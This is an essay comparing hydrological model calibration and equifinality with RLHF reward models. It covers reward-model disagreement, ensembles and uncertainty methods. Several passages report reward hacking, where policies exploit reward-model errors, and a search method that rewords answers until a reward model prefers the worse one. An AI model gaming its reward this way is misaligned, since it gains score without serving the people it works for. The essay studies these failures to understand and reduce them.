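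A stronger pull of this kind may explain the most persistent gap in the study, which was between reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That group kept the part of the network that predicts words and added a penalty to preserve the original model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that this could also have preserved the original preferences, so the result does not show that 630,000 pairs are too few to close the gap in ordinary training.

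There is stronger evidence that the difference begins in pretraining. Even before any reward training, the Llama and Gemma language models gave agency and communion words different probabilities, with the same pattern as in the reward models. Christian and colleagues turned this difference into a score, using the fact that the log-ratio of two policies' probabilities can serve as a reward:

r(x, y) = C(x) + β · ln(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x))

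The log-ratio of policies π₂ and π₁, multiplied by β, gives a reward that would turn π₁ into π₂ under a KL penalty of weight β. The log-ratio was then weighted by each word's average probability under the two models, so that words neither model would use did not dominate the results. In all 21 comparisons of a Llama with a Gemma model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" as the greatest thing ever. The gap generally grew with model size, so developers cannot expect a larger base model to be a more neutral starting point.

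In RLHF, pretraining can influence the final policy twice, through the reward model and through the reference policy in the KL penalty, because both are pretrained models that developers have trained further. If both come from the same model family, the penalty may keep the policy close to the same preferences the reward model inherited.

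## Tests outside the conditions of calibration and training

A good fit to the original data cannot show whether regularization led to a good solution, because the alternatives fit those data too. Hydrologists and AI developers learn more from tests under new conditions, where the solutions can produce different results.

### Calibrating on wet years and testing on dry ones

Hydrologists routinely check a model with a split-sample test, in which they calibrate it on one part of a record and use it to predict the rest. If the weather was similar in both parts, parameter sets that would give different predictions in a drought may all pass.

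Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a series of tests, with harder tests for models intended for harder tasks. In a differential split-sample test, a modeller who wants to predict streamflow in a drier climate calibrates the model on wet years and tests it on dry ones. To predict streamflow where nobody has measured it, the modeller calibrates the model on one catchment and tests it on a neighbouring one. The hardest test changes both the catchment and the climate. Klemeš called the power of these tests "rather modest" and considered even complete success necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model.

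Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, applied a more general version of the differential test to 216 catchments in southeast Australia. They used three models, with four, six and seven adjustable parameters, that calculate daily streamflow from rainfall and potential evapotranspiration (the water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited). Coron and colleagues calibrated each model on a ten-year period and tested it on every ten-year period that did not overlap with it. They then moved the calibration period forward by one year and repeated the procedure. This gave an average of 125 tests per catchment and a maximum of 156.

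A large error in a dry decade could mean that the parameters transferred badly or that the decade was hard to simulate with any parameters. To distinguish between the two, Coron and colleagues divided the error by the same model's error when calibrated on the test decade itself. A ratio of 1.2 means that using parameters from another decade increased the error by 20 percent.

The median increase was 18 to 20 percent when the two decades had similar rainfall. When the calibration decade was 15 percent wetter than the test decade, the increase was about 30 percent for two of the models and 40 percent for the third. The increase was smaller for transfers from dry decades to wet ones. The models also overestimated average runoff when calibrated on a wetter decade and underestimated it when calibrated on a drier one. This bias averaged about 20 percent when rainfall differed by 10 to 20 percent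 and potential evapotranspiration by 1 to 2 percent. Coron and colleagues note that climate models project changes of similar size for the coming decades.

The effect varied greatly between catchments. For the Rose River, the choice of calibration decade made little difference. For Pranjip Creek, the simulated flows varied widely and were higher when the calibration decade was wetter. Coron and colleagues could not explain these differences by the catchments' climate or physical characteristics, although the largest errors occurred where little of the rain becomes runoff.

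Results from France were much better. Andréassian and colleagues (2009), in *Crash tests for hydrological models*, put one of the same three models through all four of Klemeš's tests on 600 French catchments. They used a score that is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average:

| What changes between calibration and test | Median score |
|---|---|
| The period | 0.80 |
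| The period and its climate | 0.79 |
| The catchment | 0.55 |
| The catchment and the climate | 0.54 |

Here, a change of climate barely reduced model performance, while a change of catchment reduced it greatly. One likely reason is that the Australian tests were harder, because rainfall and streamflow vary unusually strongly in southeast Australia. Long droughts there remain difficult to model. *Symptoms of performance degradation during multi-annual drought* examined five models in 155 Australian catchments during a 13-year dry period and found that the models performed worse by most measures and overestimated flow.

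### Parameters that would have survived the drought

When a calibrated model fails a differential test, another parameter set may fit the wet years almost as well and the dry years better. Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2016), in *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions*, looked for such sets for five models in 86 Australian catchments. For each catchment, they separated the driest seven consecutive years from the rest of the record, then used a search algorithm to find the best compromises between fitting those years and fitting the others.

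When Fowler and colleagues calibrated one model of the Rocky River on Kangaroo Island to the wetter years, it scored 0.835 in those years (a perfect simulation scores 1) but only 0.581 in the drought. Several other parameter sets of the same model scored above 0.8 in both periods. They were therefore less than 0.035 worse in the wetter years but more than 0.2 better in the drought. This equifinality matters in practice, because many modellers would ignore the small difference in fit that separated a useful drought forecast from a poor one.

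Fowler and colleagues first defined success as a score of at least 0.7 in both periods. Ordinary calibration on the wetter years failed this standard in 282 of the 430 combinations of catchment and model. In 155 of those failures, the search found parameters for the same model that met it. With a standard of 0.8, the search found such parameters in 120 of 347 failures. In the remaining failures, no parameter set was good enough, which points to errors in the model's equations or in the data.

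The search used streamflow from both periods, so it shows that robust parameters existed but does not show that a modeller could have identified them before the drought. Fowler and colleagues present their method as a critique of the usual test and do not recommend it for calibrating models.

More flexible models do not necessarily perform better outside the conditions they were calibrated on. *Assessing rainfall runoff models for climate change* (Behfar, Booij and Nourani) compared two conventional rainfall-runoff models with a classic AI model and a deep learning model. Both kinds could reproduce the response to rainfall, but the conventional models did better in the differential test, possibly because their equations track water through a few underground stores, which restricts what they can predict in an unfamiliar climate. A reward model has no comparable equations for human preferences.

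### Freyberg's class and its repetition

Groundwater forecasts often concern changes that have never happened, such as a new well field, so the historical record may contain no suitable test period. An invented aquifer avoids this problem because its creator can calculate the correct answer. In the class that Freyberg described in 1988, groups of graduate students calibrated models of the same invented aquifer by trial and error, then forecast the heads in pumping wells after a change to a river.

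A model's fit to the heads did not indicate how well it would forecast. Some students had adjusted many parameters to match individual wells, which Hunt and colleagues say modellers often call "point calibration". Such adjustments can match a head for the wrong reason, and the match then fails when the flow changes. For example, a modeller might lower the transmissivity around a well when the real cause of its high water level is extra recharge.

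Hunt, Fienen and White (2020), in *Revisiting “An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction” after 30 years*, rebuilt the aquifer and repeated the exercise with modern software. With heads as the only observations, the solution was again not unique. When they added one flow measurement, the newer methods overcame all the problems that Freyberg had reported. A flow measurement can be so valuable because it can fix the recharge. In the aquifer between two rivers, a measured inflow of 0.5 cubic metres per day to each metre of riverbank would fix the recharge at 0.001 metres per day, and the heads would then fix the transmissivity at 100.

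The best forecasts came from a model with many pilot points, which Hunt, Fienen and White constrained with general geological knowledge. The model that fitted the data most closely forecast less well because it had also fitted errors in the data. Better software had therefore not made closeness of fit a reliable way to choose among models.

They also calculated uncertainty bounds for six forecasts. The bounds from a model with a single conductivity zone contained only three of the six correct values, while those from the models with many parameters contained all six. The formula for forecast error variance shows why a simple model's bounds can be too narrow. If recharge is known and the whole aquifer is assumed to have one conductivity, measurements from many wells all constrain the same unknown, so the null space is empty and only a small noise term remains. But the head in a pumping well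 depends strongly on the ground around it, which may be much less permeable than the average. The single-zone model excludes this possibility, so the calculated variance omits the error it can cause.

This evidence comes from six forecasts in one invented aquifer. If the bounds were meant to contain 95 percent of outcomes and the forecasts were independent, three or more misses would occur in only about one in 450 such exercises. However, heads in the same aquifer are related, so one mistake could have caused all three misses. The complex models' bounds contained every correct value, which shows that they were wide enough, but not that they were as narrow as the data allowed.

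### A forecast for Arizona

A postaudit compares an old forecast with what later happened. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, did a postaudit of a model of the Salt River and lower Santa Cruz River basins in central Arizona. In 1968, Anderson calibrated the model on about 40 years of data, up to 1964, and used it to forecast how far water levels would fall over the next ten years.

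Konikow checked the forecast in 77 wells. The predicted declines were too large by an average of 73 feet (22 metres), and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 metres). Predicted and observed changes were poorly correlated.

The forecast relied on an assumption about future pumping that was badly wrong. Konikow found that the error in total pumping could account for the average error of 73 feet, so the case is not clear evidence of equifinality, in which the model would have fitted four decades of data with the wrong parameters. The example of the two rivers shows how easily a wrong assumption about pumping can look like a wrong parameter. With a transmissivity of 100, the forecast drop in the water table at the line of wells was 0.5 metres. If people then pump only half as much as planned, the drop is 0.25 metres, and anyone who did not check the pumping might conclude that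 the transmissivity was really 200.

The pumping error does not fully explain the errors in water level. The average error accounts for about 71 percent of the mean squared error, and variation between wells accounts for the other 29 percent. Konikow found that the largest errors in water level did not occur where the errors in pumping were largest. He suggested that the model might have failed because it represented a three-dimensional aquifer in two dimensions, or because it left out land subsidence. Wrong parameters may also have contributed, but the postaudit did not isolate their effect. A cleaner test would be to rerun the original model with the actual pumping.

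### Twenty-five reward models with nearly the same accuracy

The closest equivalent for reward models is a 2023 experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues. They trained many reward models on the same data and compared them on answers that an optimizer had selected or produced. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the original article. For the news task, the reward models learned from labels on individual examples instead of comparisons.

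Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, an early Google language model, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial weights and the part of a shared text collection used to train them. For each task, the team then trained every copy as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

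All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out examples. Average accuracy on the Reddit summaries was 65.8, 69.3 and 71.4 percent at the three sizes, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points. It was 66.7 to 69.2 percent on the helpful replies and 86.7 to 91.3 percent on the news summaries. The largest standard deviation in any group was 1.2 points.

Equal accuracy is a weaker condition than an equal fit to every observation. Two models that are each right on 71 percent of pairs could disagree on up to 58 percent of them if they never made the same mistake. The experiment is therefore an example of equifinality, not of an exact null space.

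The reward models disagreed more once they had to choose the best of several answers. With the 3-billion-parameter models and the Reddit posts, two reward models picked the same summary this often:

| Number of summaries to choose from | Same pretrained copy | Different pretrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86 percent | 78 percent |
| 16 | 57 percent | 40 percent |
| 64 | 43 percent | 26 percent |

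The reward models disagreed more than would be expected just from having more candidates, several of which may be almost equally good. With 64 candidates, a reward model rated its own choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Reward models from the same pretrained copy rated that choice only 1.96 points above the average, and those from other copies only 1.68. The gap did not disappear in larger models.

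Changing the pretraining seed alone changed which answers a reward model preferred, even though the copies had the same architecture and were pretrained on samples of the same text. It hardly affected accuracy. In aquifer terms, the random starting point influenced a part of the solution that the preference data did not determine well. Christian and colleagues later found different values in reward models built on different families of language models, but those families differed in many ways at once.

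During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled five summaries per post from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and differed most between reward models from different pretrained copies. Each policy had adapted to the particular reward model that trained it.

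### What combining reward models repaired

Eisenstein and colleagues next combined the scores of five reward models, hoping the models would make different mistakes. In one kind of ensemble, each model started from a different pretrained copy, while in the other, all five started from the same copy and differed only in the seed used for reward training. The combined score was the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers an answer's score when the models disagree. The choice mattered little, and the plain mean was usually among the best.

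A larger reward model, with an accuracy of 79.5 percent on the Reddit task, evaluated the results. When single 3-billion-parameter reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, the larger model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3 percent of the time. This rose to 87.3 percent for an ensemble built from one pretrained copy and 90.0 percent for an ensemble built from five pretrained copies.

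The benefit was larger in reinforcement learning, where the policy can move further from its starting point. The next table gives the judge's average score for policies trained on the Reddit task. The ensembles use the mean.

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.03 | KL weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, 770 million parameters | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Five models from one pretrained copy, same size | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
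| Five models from five pretrained copies, same size | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| Five models from five pretrained copies, 220 million parameters | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

With a single reward model, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's rating of the policy, although it left the policy freer to increase its reward. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward model. The ensemble from five pretrained copies prevented the decline at this size, but not with the smallest models.

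The judge was itself a T5 model trained on the same preference data, so it could share the errors it was supposed to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data, to compare the answers. Its comparisons also favoured the ensembles, but revealed more reward hacking than the first judge's had. Hydrologists can avoid this problem in a split-sample test because a gauge measures streamflow independently of the model.

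### Errors that every member shared

Some changes in the policies appeared with every reward model Eisenstein and colleagues used, and the ensembles did not prevent them. On the Reddit task, the policy trained with the ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied passages twice as long from the post. On the news task, where training rewarded consistency with the article, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

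In the helpfulness task, the policies began to write lists. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was roughly the same among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, lists made up about half the answers for the ensemble and for three of its five members.

A very small error in the reward could have caused this. The KL penalty in the list experiment had a weight of 0.05, so by the formula for the penalized policy, a constant bonus b for lists multiplies their odds by exp(b / 0.05). If the policy initially wrote lists 8 percent of the time, raising this to 50 percent means multiplying the odds by 11.5, which takes a bonus of only 0.12 points. In the Bradley–Terry model, that bonus shifts an even choice between a list and a paragraph to 53 percent against 47 in favor of the list. Such an error would have almost no visible effect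 on measured accuracy, even though optimization made lists six times as common.

The increase in length had a more obvious source. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, and the reward models extended this preference to lengths far beyond those in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Agreement among five models was therefore poor evidence that a long summary was good.

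### Newer tests of reward models

The T5 models are small and old by 2026 standards, but newer reward models also have difficulty outside familiar comparisons. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 of them on 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in a set respond to the same request in different styles, and each style best suits a different prompt. In one set, a short formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who needs precise legal wording, while a long, casual explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

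The best reward model chose the right answer in 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best result for ranking the right answer above all three others was 49 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Again, high accuracy on pairs did not guarantee a good choice from a larger set.

These results show that reward models often fail to adjust to what a particular user wants. They do not show that models with the same fit disagree, because the 24 models differed in training data and size. The models' errors could come from an ambiguous reward, but they could also come from having too few examples in which the prompt asked for a particular style. Separating these explanations would require repeating the 2023 experiment with current models that differ only in their seeds.

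### How an optimizer finds errors

In a differential split-sample test, the model does not affect the conditions it is tested under. Parameters that overestimate flow in dry years do not make a drought more likely. By contrast, optimizing a policy against a reward model itself causes distribution shift, because the reward model helps determine which answers the policy gives. The reward model's errors therefore influence which answers it later has to score.

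Even choosing the highest-scoring of several answers has this effect. Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 respectively. The error averages zero for an answer chosen at random. The highest-scoring of 16 answers scores 1.97 above the mean on average, of which 1.58 is quality and 0.39 is error. With 64 answers, the score rises to about 2.6 above the mean and the error to about 0.5.

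Under these assumptions, error always makes up 20 percent of the apparent gain. The results for the largest models on the Reddit task were similar. About 24 percent of the gain disappeared when it was measured with reward models from other pretrained copies, whether there were 2 candidates or 64. The true share of error was probably higher, because this comparison cannot detect errors common to all the copies.

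Rare, large errors are more dangerous, and they can occur even when the average error, which Fluri and colleagues studied, is low. Suppose one answer in 50 receives 5 undeserved points. An answer picked at random has those points 2 percent of the time, but the highest-scoring of 64 answers has them about 70 percent of the time, because the 64 usually include at least one such answer and it almost always scores highest.

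An optimizer can also create errors that random sampling would almost never produce. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a program that finds the words that most affect a reward model's score and has GPT-4o replace them without changing the meaning, repeating this until the reward model prefers the worse answer. Simpler changes can also work. In one case, a reward model reversed its preference between a correct and an incorrect date after the correct answer was labeled as possibly misleading and the incorrect one as helpful and safe. Such a search shows that these errors exist but not how often they occur in ordinary answers, though their existence may matter more than their frequency when a policy is trained on the score.

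### Optimizing pumping on a groundwater model

Water managers can also use a program to search a calibrated model for the best well sites and pumping rates. Here again, the search tends to select sites that the model overestimates. Suppose a town compares 16 sites where the natural logarithm of transmissivity has a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates of that logarithm have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The site with the highest estimate will typically be about a third less transmissive than estimated. If the drop in the water table is inversely proportional to transmissivity, the drop at that site will be about 1.5 times the forecast.

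The town can correct this forecast if it knows how much transmissivity usually varies in the region. Moving the logarithm of every estimate a fifth of the way towards the regional average removes the error on average, and a Tikhonov penalty with realistic weights has much the same effect. The correction does not change which site looks best, but it gives the town a realistic expectation of the yield. For a language model, the choice of answer is what matters, so developers would need to know which answers have the largest errors in their scores, and these may be answers that nobody has seen yet.

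A pumping optimizer can exploit errors in the model's equations, too. In the aquifer between two rivers, a line of wells at a distance a from one river lowers the head at the wells by

q · a · (L − a) / (T · L)

With a transmissivity of 100 and the planned pumping of 0.2 cubic metres per day per metre, the drop is 50 centimetres if the wells are at the midpoint but only 2 centimetres if they are 10 metres from the river. Part of this advantage is real, because the wells draw on the river, but the model keeps the river level fixed however much water they take. If the optimizer raises pumping to 1 cubic metre per day, the forecast drop is still only 10 centimetres. Before pumping, the aquifer supplied the nearer river with 0.5 cubic metres per day for each metre of bank. Now it would take 0.49 from the river. Along 10 kilometres, the river would lose 4,900 cubic metres per day to the aquifer,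 which would make little difference to a large river but could dry up a small stream.

The effect is therefore of the same kind, but groundwater physics limits it more tightly. In an aquifer whose transmissivity does not change with the water level, the effects of separate wells add up. For ten wells, 100 numbers determine how much pumping at each well lowers the head there and at the other nine. If the program can choose among ten rates for each well, it has ten billion schemes to compare, but every error in the forecast drops comes from errors in those 100 numbers. A hydrologist who knows roughly how large those errors could be can bound the forecast error for every scheme. A reward model's scores for ten billion answers have no such simple relationship, so checking a hundred of them may reveal little about the one the optimizer will choose.

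## How hydrologists represent the range of models that fit

A single calibrated model gives one forecast, even when other parameter sets fit almost as well and would give different forecasts. Hydrologists have therefore developed ways to find many of the models that fit and report the range of their forecasts. Most of these methods sample the possible solutions, so their results depend on how thoroughly they search.

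### GLUE step by step

Generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation, or GLUE, needs only a model that someone can run many times. Vrugt, ter Braak and colleagues (2008), in *Equifinality of formal (DREAM) and informal (GLUE) Bayesian approaches in hydrologic modeling?*, set out the procedure in six steps:

1. Choose a range or probability distribution for each parameter, and draw many parameter sets at random.
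2. Run the model with each set and score its fit to the observations.
3. Reject the sets that score below a threshold. The rest are "behavioural".
4. Divide each remaining score by their total, which turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
5. Give the forecast from each remaining set its weight.
6. Sort the forecasts and read off the bounds, usually so that 5 percent of the weight lies below them and 5 percent above.

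The modeller chooses the score, most commonly 1 divided by the variance of the model's errors, raised to some power. A power of zero weights every behavioural set equally, and a very high power gives nearly all the weight to the best one.

The aquifer between two rivers can serve as a small example. The measured head at the midpoint is 1.25 metres, and the town wants to know how far its planned line of wells will lower the water table. Suppose the modeller draws six parameter sets, rejects those with an error of more than 10 centimetres, and uses a power of 1:

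| Recharge (metres per day) | Transmissivity (square metres per day) | Predicted head (metres) | Weight | Forecast drop (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00065 | 62.5 | 1.30 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.0012 | 125 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.00108 | 100 | 1.35 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.0023 | 250 | 1.15 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.625 | Rejected | – |
| 0.002 | 100 | 2.50 | Rejected | – |

The first two sets have half the error of the next two, so they get four times the weight. The average forecast is a drop of 0.55 metres, with bounds of 0.20 and 0.80.

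A real application uses thousands of sets. If the modeller draws recharge evenly from 0.0005 to 0.003 and transmissivity evenly from 50 to 300, about 11 percent of the sets pass. Weighting these equally gives bounds on the drop of 0.17 and 0.61 metres. If the modeller draws the logarithms evenly instead, low transmissivities become more common and the bounds become 0.19 and 0.90 metres. Tightening the threshold from 10 centimetres to 1 would hardly change either result, because the head determines only the ratio of recharge to transmissivity. The upper bound here depends mainly on how the modeller chose to sample the parameters in the first step.

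Random sampling also becomes inefficient as parameters are added. If a model has ten parameters and each must lie in the right tenth of its range, only one set in ten billion will fit. Vrugt and colleagues warn that even billions of runs may produce only a handful of good sets.

A reward model has millions or billions of weights, and setting them at random would give meaningless scores. Applying GLUE would therefore require a reward function with only a few parameters, each with a plausible range, such as the weights on accuracy and length in the earlier example.

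### The dispute over informal likelihoods

In statistics, a likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given model, which includes a model of the errors. GLUE lets modellers use informal scores instead. Mantovan and Todini (2006) called GLUE incoherent for this reason. Martina and Mantovan (2007) repeated the objection that GLUE does not extract information from the observations efficiently.

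The difference is easiest to see with two models whose error variances differ by 2 percent. The usual GLUE score gives the better model 1.02 times the weight of the other, however many observations there are. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the formal likelihood is proportional to

(error variance)^(−N/2)

where N is the number of observations. With 10 observations, the formal likelihood favours the better model by 1.1 to 1. With 1,000, it does so by about 20,000 to 1, which effectively rejects the other model.

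Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues (2008), in *Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method*, tested GLUE on a linear rainfall-runoff model for which the correct uncertainty can be calculated exactly. GLUE generally failed to reproduce that uncertainty when it used informal scores. They concluded that an arbitrary likelihood gives "arbitrary results without statistical validity". They also pointed out that most applications calculate bounds only for the model's average prediction. These bounds leave out the remaining error around that prediction, so they can't be expected to contain 90 percent of future observations.

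Beven had answered similar objections from statisticians in his 2005 manifesto. He argued that formal methods usually assume that the model's structure is correct and treat its errors like measurement errors. In hydrology, the errors also come from poor rainfall data and from the model itself, and are often much larger than any plausible measurement error. *Concepts of Information Content and Likelihood in Parameter Calibration* (2014), a self-described polemic by developers of GLUE, explains why this can make a formal likelihood overconfident. Errors from a lack of knowledge may differ from one storm to the next, with no stable pattern, so treating them as random exaggerates the information in the data.

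For example, suppose rain gauges missed most of a storm, so the river carried away more water than the gauges recorded. A model that usually predicts too much runoff would fit this flood better than a more accurate model. If its error variance over 1,000 days were 2 percent lower as a result, its formal likelihood would be 20,000 times that of the more accurate model. The 2014 paper recommends leaving such events out of calibration.

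The two sides agree about much of the mathematics. Beven, Smith and Freer (2008), in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, showed that formal Bayesian inference is a special case of GLUE that requires very strong assumptions about the errors. Stedinger and colleagues found that GLUE agrees with standard statistics when it uses a valid likelihood. The two sides disagree about whether hydrologists can usually find one.

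### A comparison on two rivers

Vrugt and colleagues tried both approaches on the Leaf River and the French Broad River in the United States, using a rainfall-runoff model with five parameters. For GLUE, they ran 100,000 random parameter sets and kept the best 1 percent. For the formal approach, they used DREAM, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the possible parameter values in random steps and spends more time on the more probable ones. The formal approach also included a term for errors that persist from one day to the next, and a correction factor for the rainfall in each of nearly 60 storms.

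They then counted how many streamflow observations fell within each method's 95 percent bounds:

| River and period | Formal: observations inside | Formal: average width (cubic metres per second) | GLUE: observations inside | GLUE: average width (cubic metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, calibration | 94.2 percent | 18.2 | 76.9 percent | 20.6 |
| Leaf, later years | 92.2 percent | 30.3 | 72.1 percent | 30.9 |
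| French Broad, calibration | 94.8 percent | 15.9 | 88.4 percent | 17.1 |
| French Broad, later years | 93.2 percent | 18.4 | 88.8 percent | 22.8 |

GLUE's bounds were wider on average but contained fewer observations. GLUE varied only the five model parameters, so when the gauges recorded too little rain, all the behavioural models could predict too little flow. Vrugt and colleagues emphasize that the two methods gave similar estimates of total uncertainty, which is true of the widths of the bounds. But on the Leaf River in later years, 28 percent of observations fell outside GLUE's bounds, when only 5 percent should have. The test does not show how much of the difference between the methods came from GLUE's informal score, because only the formal method could correct the rainfall.

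The parameter estimates differed much more. The behavioural sets from GLUE covered almost the whole starting range of each parameter, while the formal method narrowed each parameter to a small part of its range. Vrugt and colleagues therefore ask whether equifinality might result from a weak inference method that attributes every error to the parameters. The question is fair for parameter sets that are accepted only because the threshold is loose, but it does not apply to an exact null space, because moving the parameters along one leaves the formal likelihood unchanged too.

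The Bradley–Terry model gives preference learning a formal likelihood by assigning a probability to every choice. This likelihood can be overconfident in the same way. If one reward model's average log-likelihood per vote is higher by 0.01, 1,000 independent votes favour it by about 22,000 to 1. But if many of the votes came from one annotator who always chose the longer answer, they would contain much less information about what people in general prefer.

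### Limits of acceptability

If modellers keep the best 1 percent of the sampled models, some will always pass, even if all of them are bad. Beven proposed that modellers instead set limits of acceptability before they run the model. They decide how far a prediction may differ from each observation, and they reject any parameter set whose predictions fall outside these limits. If no set passes, they have to question the model or the data.

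The limits should allow for differences in scale between measurements and predictions, as well as reading errors. Beven notes that a model may predict the average soil moisture in a grid cell several metres wide, while the instrument measures a sample a few centimetres across. In the aquifer example, a modeller might allow 2 centimetres for reading error and 3 for the difference between the head in the well and the average head in its cell. Predictions would then have to lie between 1.20 and 1.30 metres, and only the first two of the six parameter sets would pass.

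Beven's manifesto includes an application to a soil acidification model, in which modellers judged each parameter set by whether its predicted concentrations fell within acceptable limits on particular dates. Such limits make the modeller's judgement visible but not objective. They also do not set a probability that future observations will fall within the forecast bounds.

Developers could set similar limits for a reward model if enough people judged the same pair of answers. If 73 out of 100 people preferred one answer, two standard errors would be about 9 percentage points, so an acceptable reward model would have to predict a share between 64 and 82 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that range corresponds to a gap between the two scores of 0.6 to 1.5. A single vote on a pair gives almost no basis for such limits, so developers would have to decide which pairs are similar enough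 to group together.

### Null-space Monte Carlo

Null-space Monte Carlo avoids most of GLUE's wasted runs by starting from a calibrated model. The modeller draws a random parameter set that is geologically plausible, subtracts the calibrated values, and keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the null space. Adding this part to the calibrated values gives a new model that should fit about as well. The modeller repeats this many times and makes a forecast with each new model.

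Suppose calibrating the model of the aquifer between two rivers gave a recharge of 0.00141 and a transmissivity of 141, and the random draw is 0.001 and 300. The draw predicts a head of only 0.42 metres. Applying only its null-space part multiplies both calibrated values by 1.22, to 0.00173 and 173. The predicted head is still 1.25 metres, but the forecast drop at the wells changes from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

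Most models are not linear, so a step along the null space usually worsens the fit and the modeller has to recalibrate. In the row of cells with two known heads, transmissivities of 500, 500 and 500 give the correct head loss of 3 metres. A null-space step to 250, 625 and 625 raises the loss to 3.6 metres. At the calibrated values, the loss changes fastest when all three transmissivities change equally, so the modeller adds about 70 to each. This gives 320, 695 and 695 and restores the loss to 3 metres. The head just past the first interface is now 8.44 metres instead of 9, so the recalibrated model still gives a different forecast.

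Recalibration is often quick because the new model starts close to a good fit. But the method calculates the null space at only one calibrated solution. If the set of solutions is curved, as Ramgraber and Bestuzheva warn, random steps from that solution may miss good fits far away.

For a reward model, recalibration would mean further training on the same preference data. Finding the null space would be harder, because with 100,000 pairs and 3 billion weights, a full table of how each score gap responds to each weight would contain 300 trillion numbers. Developers could restrict the method to the last layer, which usually has only a few thousand weights. The score is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, so the directions that do not affect the score gaps would leave them unchanged however far the weights moved. This would not detect ambiguity in the earlier layers, which determine the features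 that the last layer can use.

Developers would also need plausible random draws. A hydrologist can base them on what is known about the local rock, but nobody has comparable knowledge about a neural network's weights.

### Ensemble smoothers

An iterative ensemble smoother starts with a set of random models and adjusts all of them together until they fit. It developed from the ensemble Kalman filter, which Evensen introduced in 1994 and which forecasters use to combine weather models with new measurements. Iglesias, Law and Stuart (2012), in *Ensemble Kalman Methods for Inverse Problems*, describe a closely related method and apply it to groundwater. In each round, every member's parameters u change to

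u + C_up (C_pp + Γ)⁻¹ (y + noise − G(u))

Here y contains the measurements, and G(u) contains the member's predictions. Γ describes the measurement errors, and the added noise has the same distribution. C_up is the covariance between parameters and predictions across the ensemble, and C_pp is the covariance among the predictions. For example, if members with a high transmissivity in some cell tend to predict heads that are too low, the formula lowers the transmissivity there. The method needs no derivatives, and each round takes only one model run per member.

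Iglesias and colleagues prove that every ensemble member remains a weighted combination of the initial members, so an ensemble of 100 can explore at most 100 of the 10,000 independent directions in a model with 10,000 parameters. If all the initial transmissivity fields are smooth, no update can produce a sharp edge. Iglesias and colleagues use this restriction as regularization because they want a single good estimate. When hydrologists use an ensemble to represent uncertainty, the same restriction excludes many possible solutions.

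A small ensemble also loses spread for another reason. Suppose there are 50 wells with very accurate readings, and a forecast depends on a part of the aquifer that has no effect on any of them. The readings then contain no information about the forecast, and its uncertainty should stay the same. In a finite ensemble, however, the forecast will be slightly correlated with the predicted heads by chance, and the update treats this correlation as real. For a linear model with J members and n accurate, independent measurements, the update removes on average a fraction

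n / (J − 1)

of the forecast's variance. With 1,001 members, the loss is 5 percent. With 101 members it is half, and with 51 members the spread disappears completely, so every member makes the same forecast although the data say nothing about it. Hydrologists call this kind of collapse filter inbreeding.

One common remedy is localization, in which the modeller ignores correlations between a measurement and distant parts of the aquifer. This works because wells mostly respond to the ground around them. A reward model's weights have no spatial positions, so developers would need another way to decide which correlations are accidental.

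Applying a smoother to reward models would raise other difficulties. The update is designed for numerical measurements with roughly normal errors, so developers would first have to turn groups of votes into estimated score gaps. The update also adds and subtracts the parameters of different ensemble members, which can damage neural networks that were trained from different starting points. An ensemble of 100 reward models varies in only 99 directions around its average. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons could determine the models' positions along most of those directions quite precisely, leaving 100 nearly identical reward models and billions of unexplored directions.

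### Calculating outer bounds

Ramgraber and Bestuzheva's method treats the flow equation, the measurements and the initial limits on each quantity as constraints and calculates, without sampling, the smallest and largest values of each quantity that satisfy them all. The earlier calculation for the planned wells, in which the limits on recharge gave a drop of 0.17 to 1 metre, is a simple example. For the same limits, GLUE gave an upper bound of 0.61 or 0.90 metres, depending on how the modeller drew the samples. The interval from the constraints does not depend on sampling, but it does not show which values are more likely.

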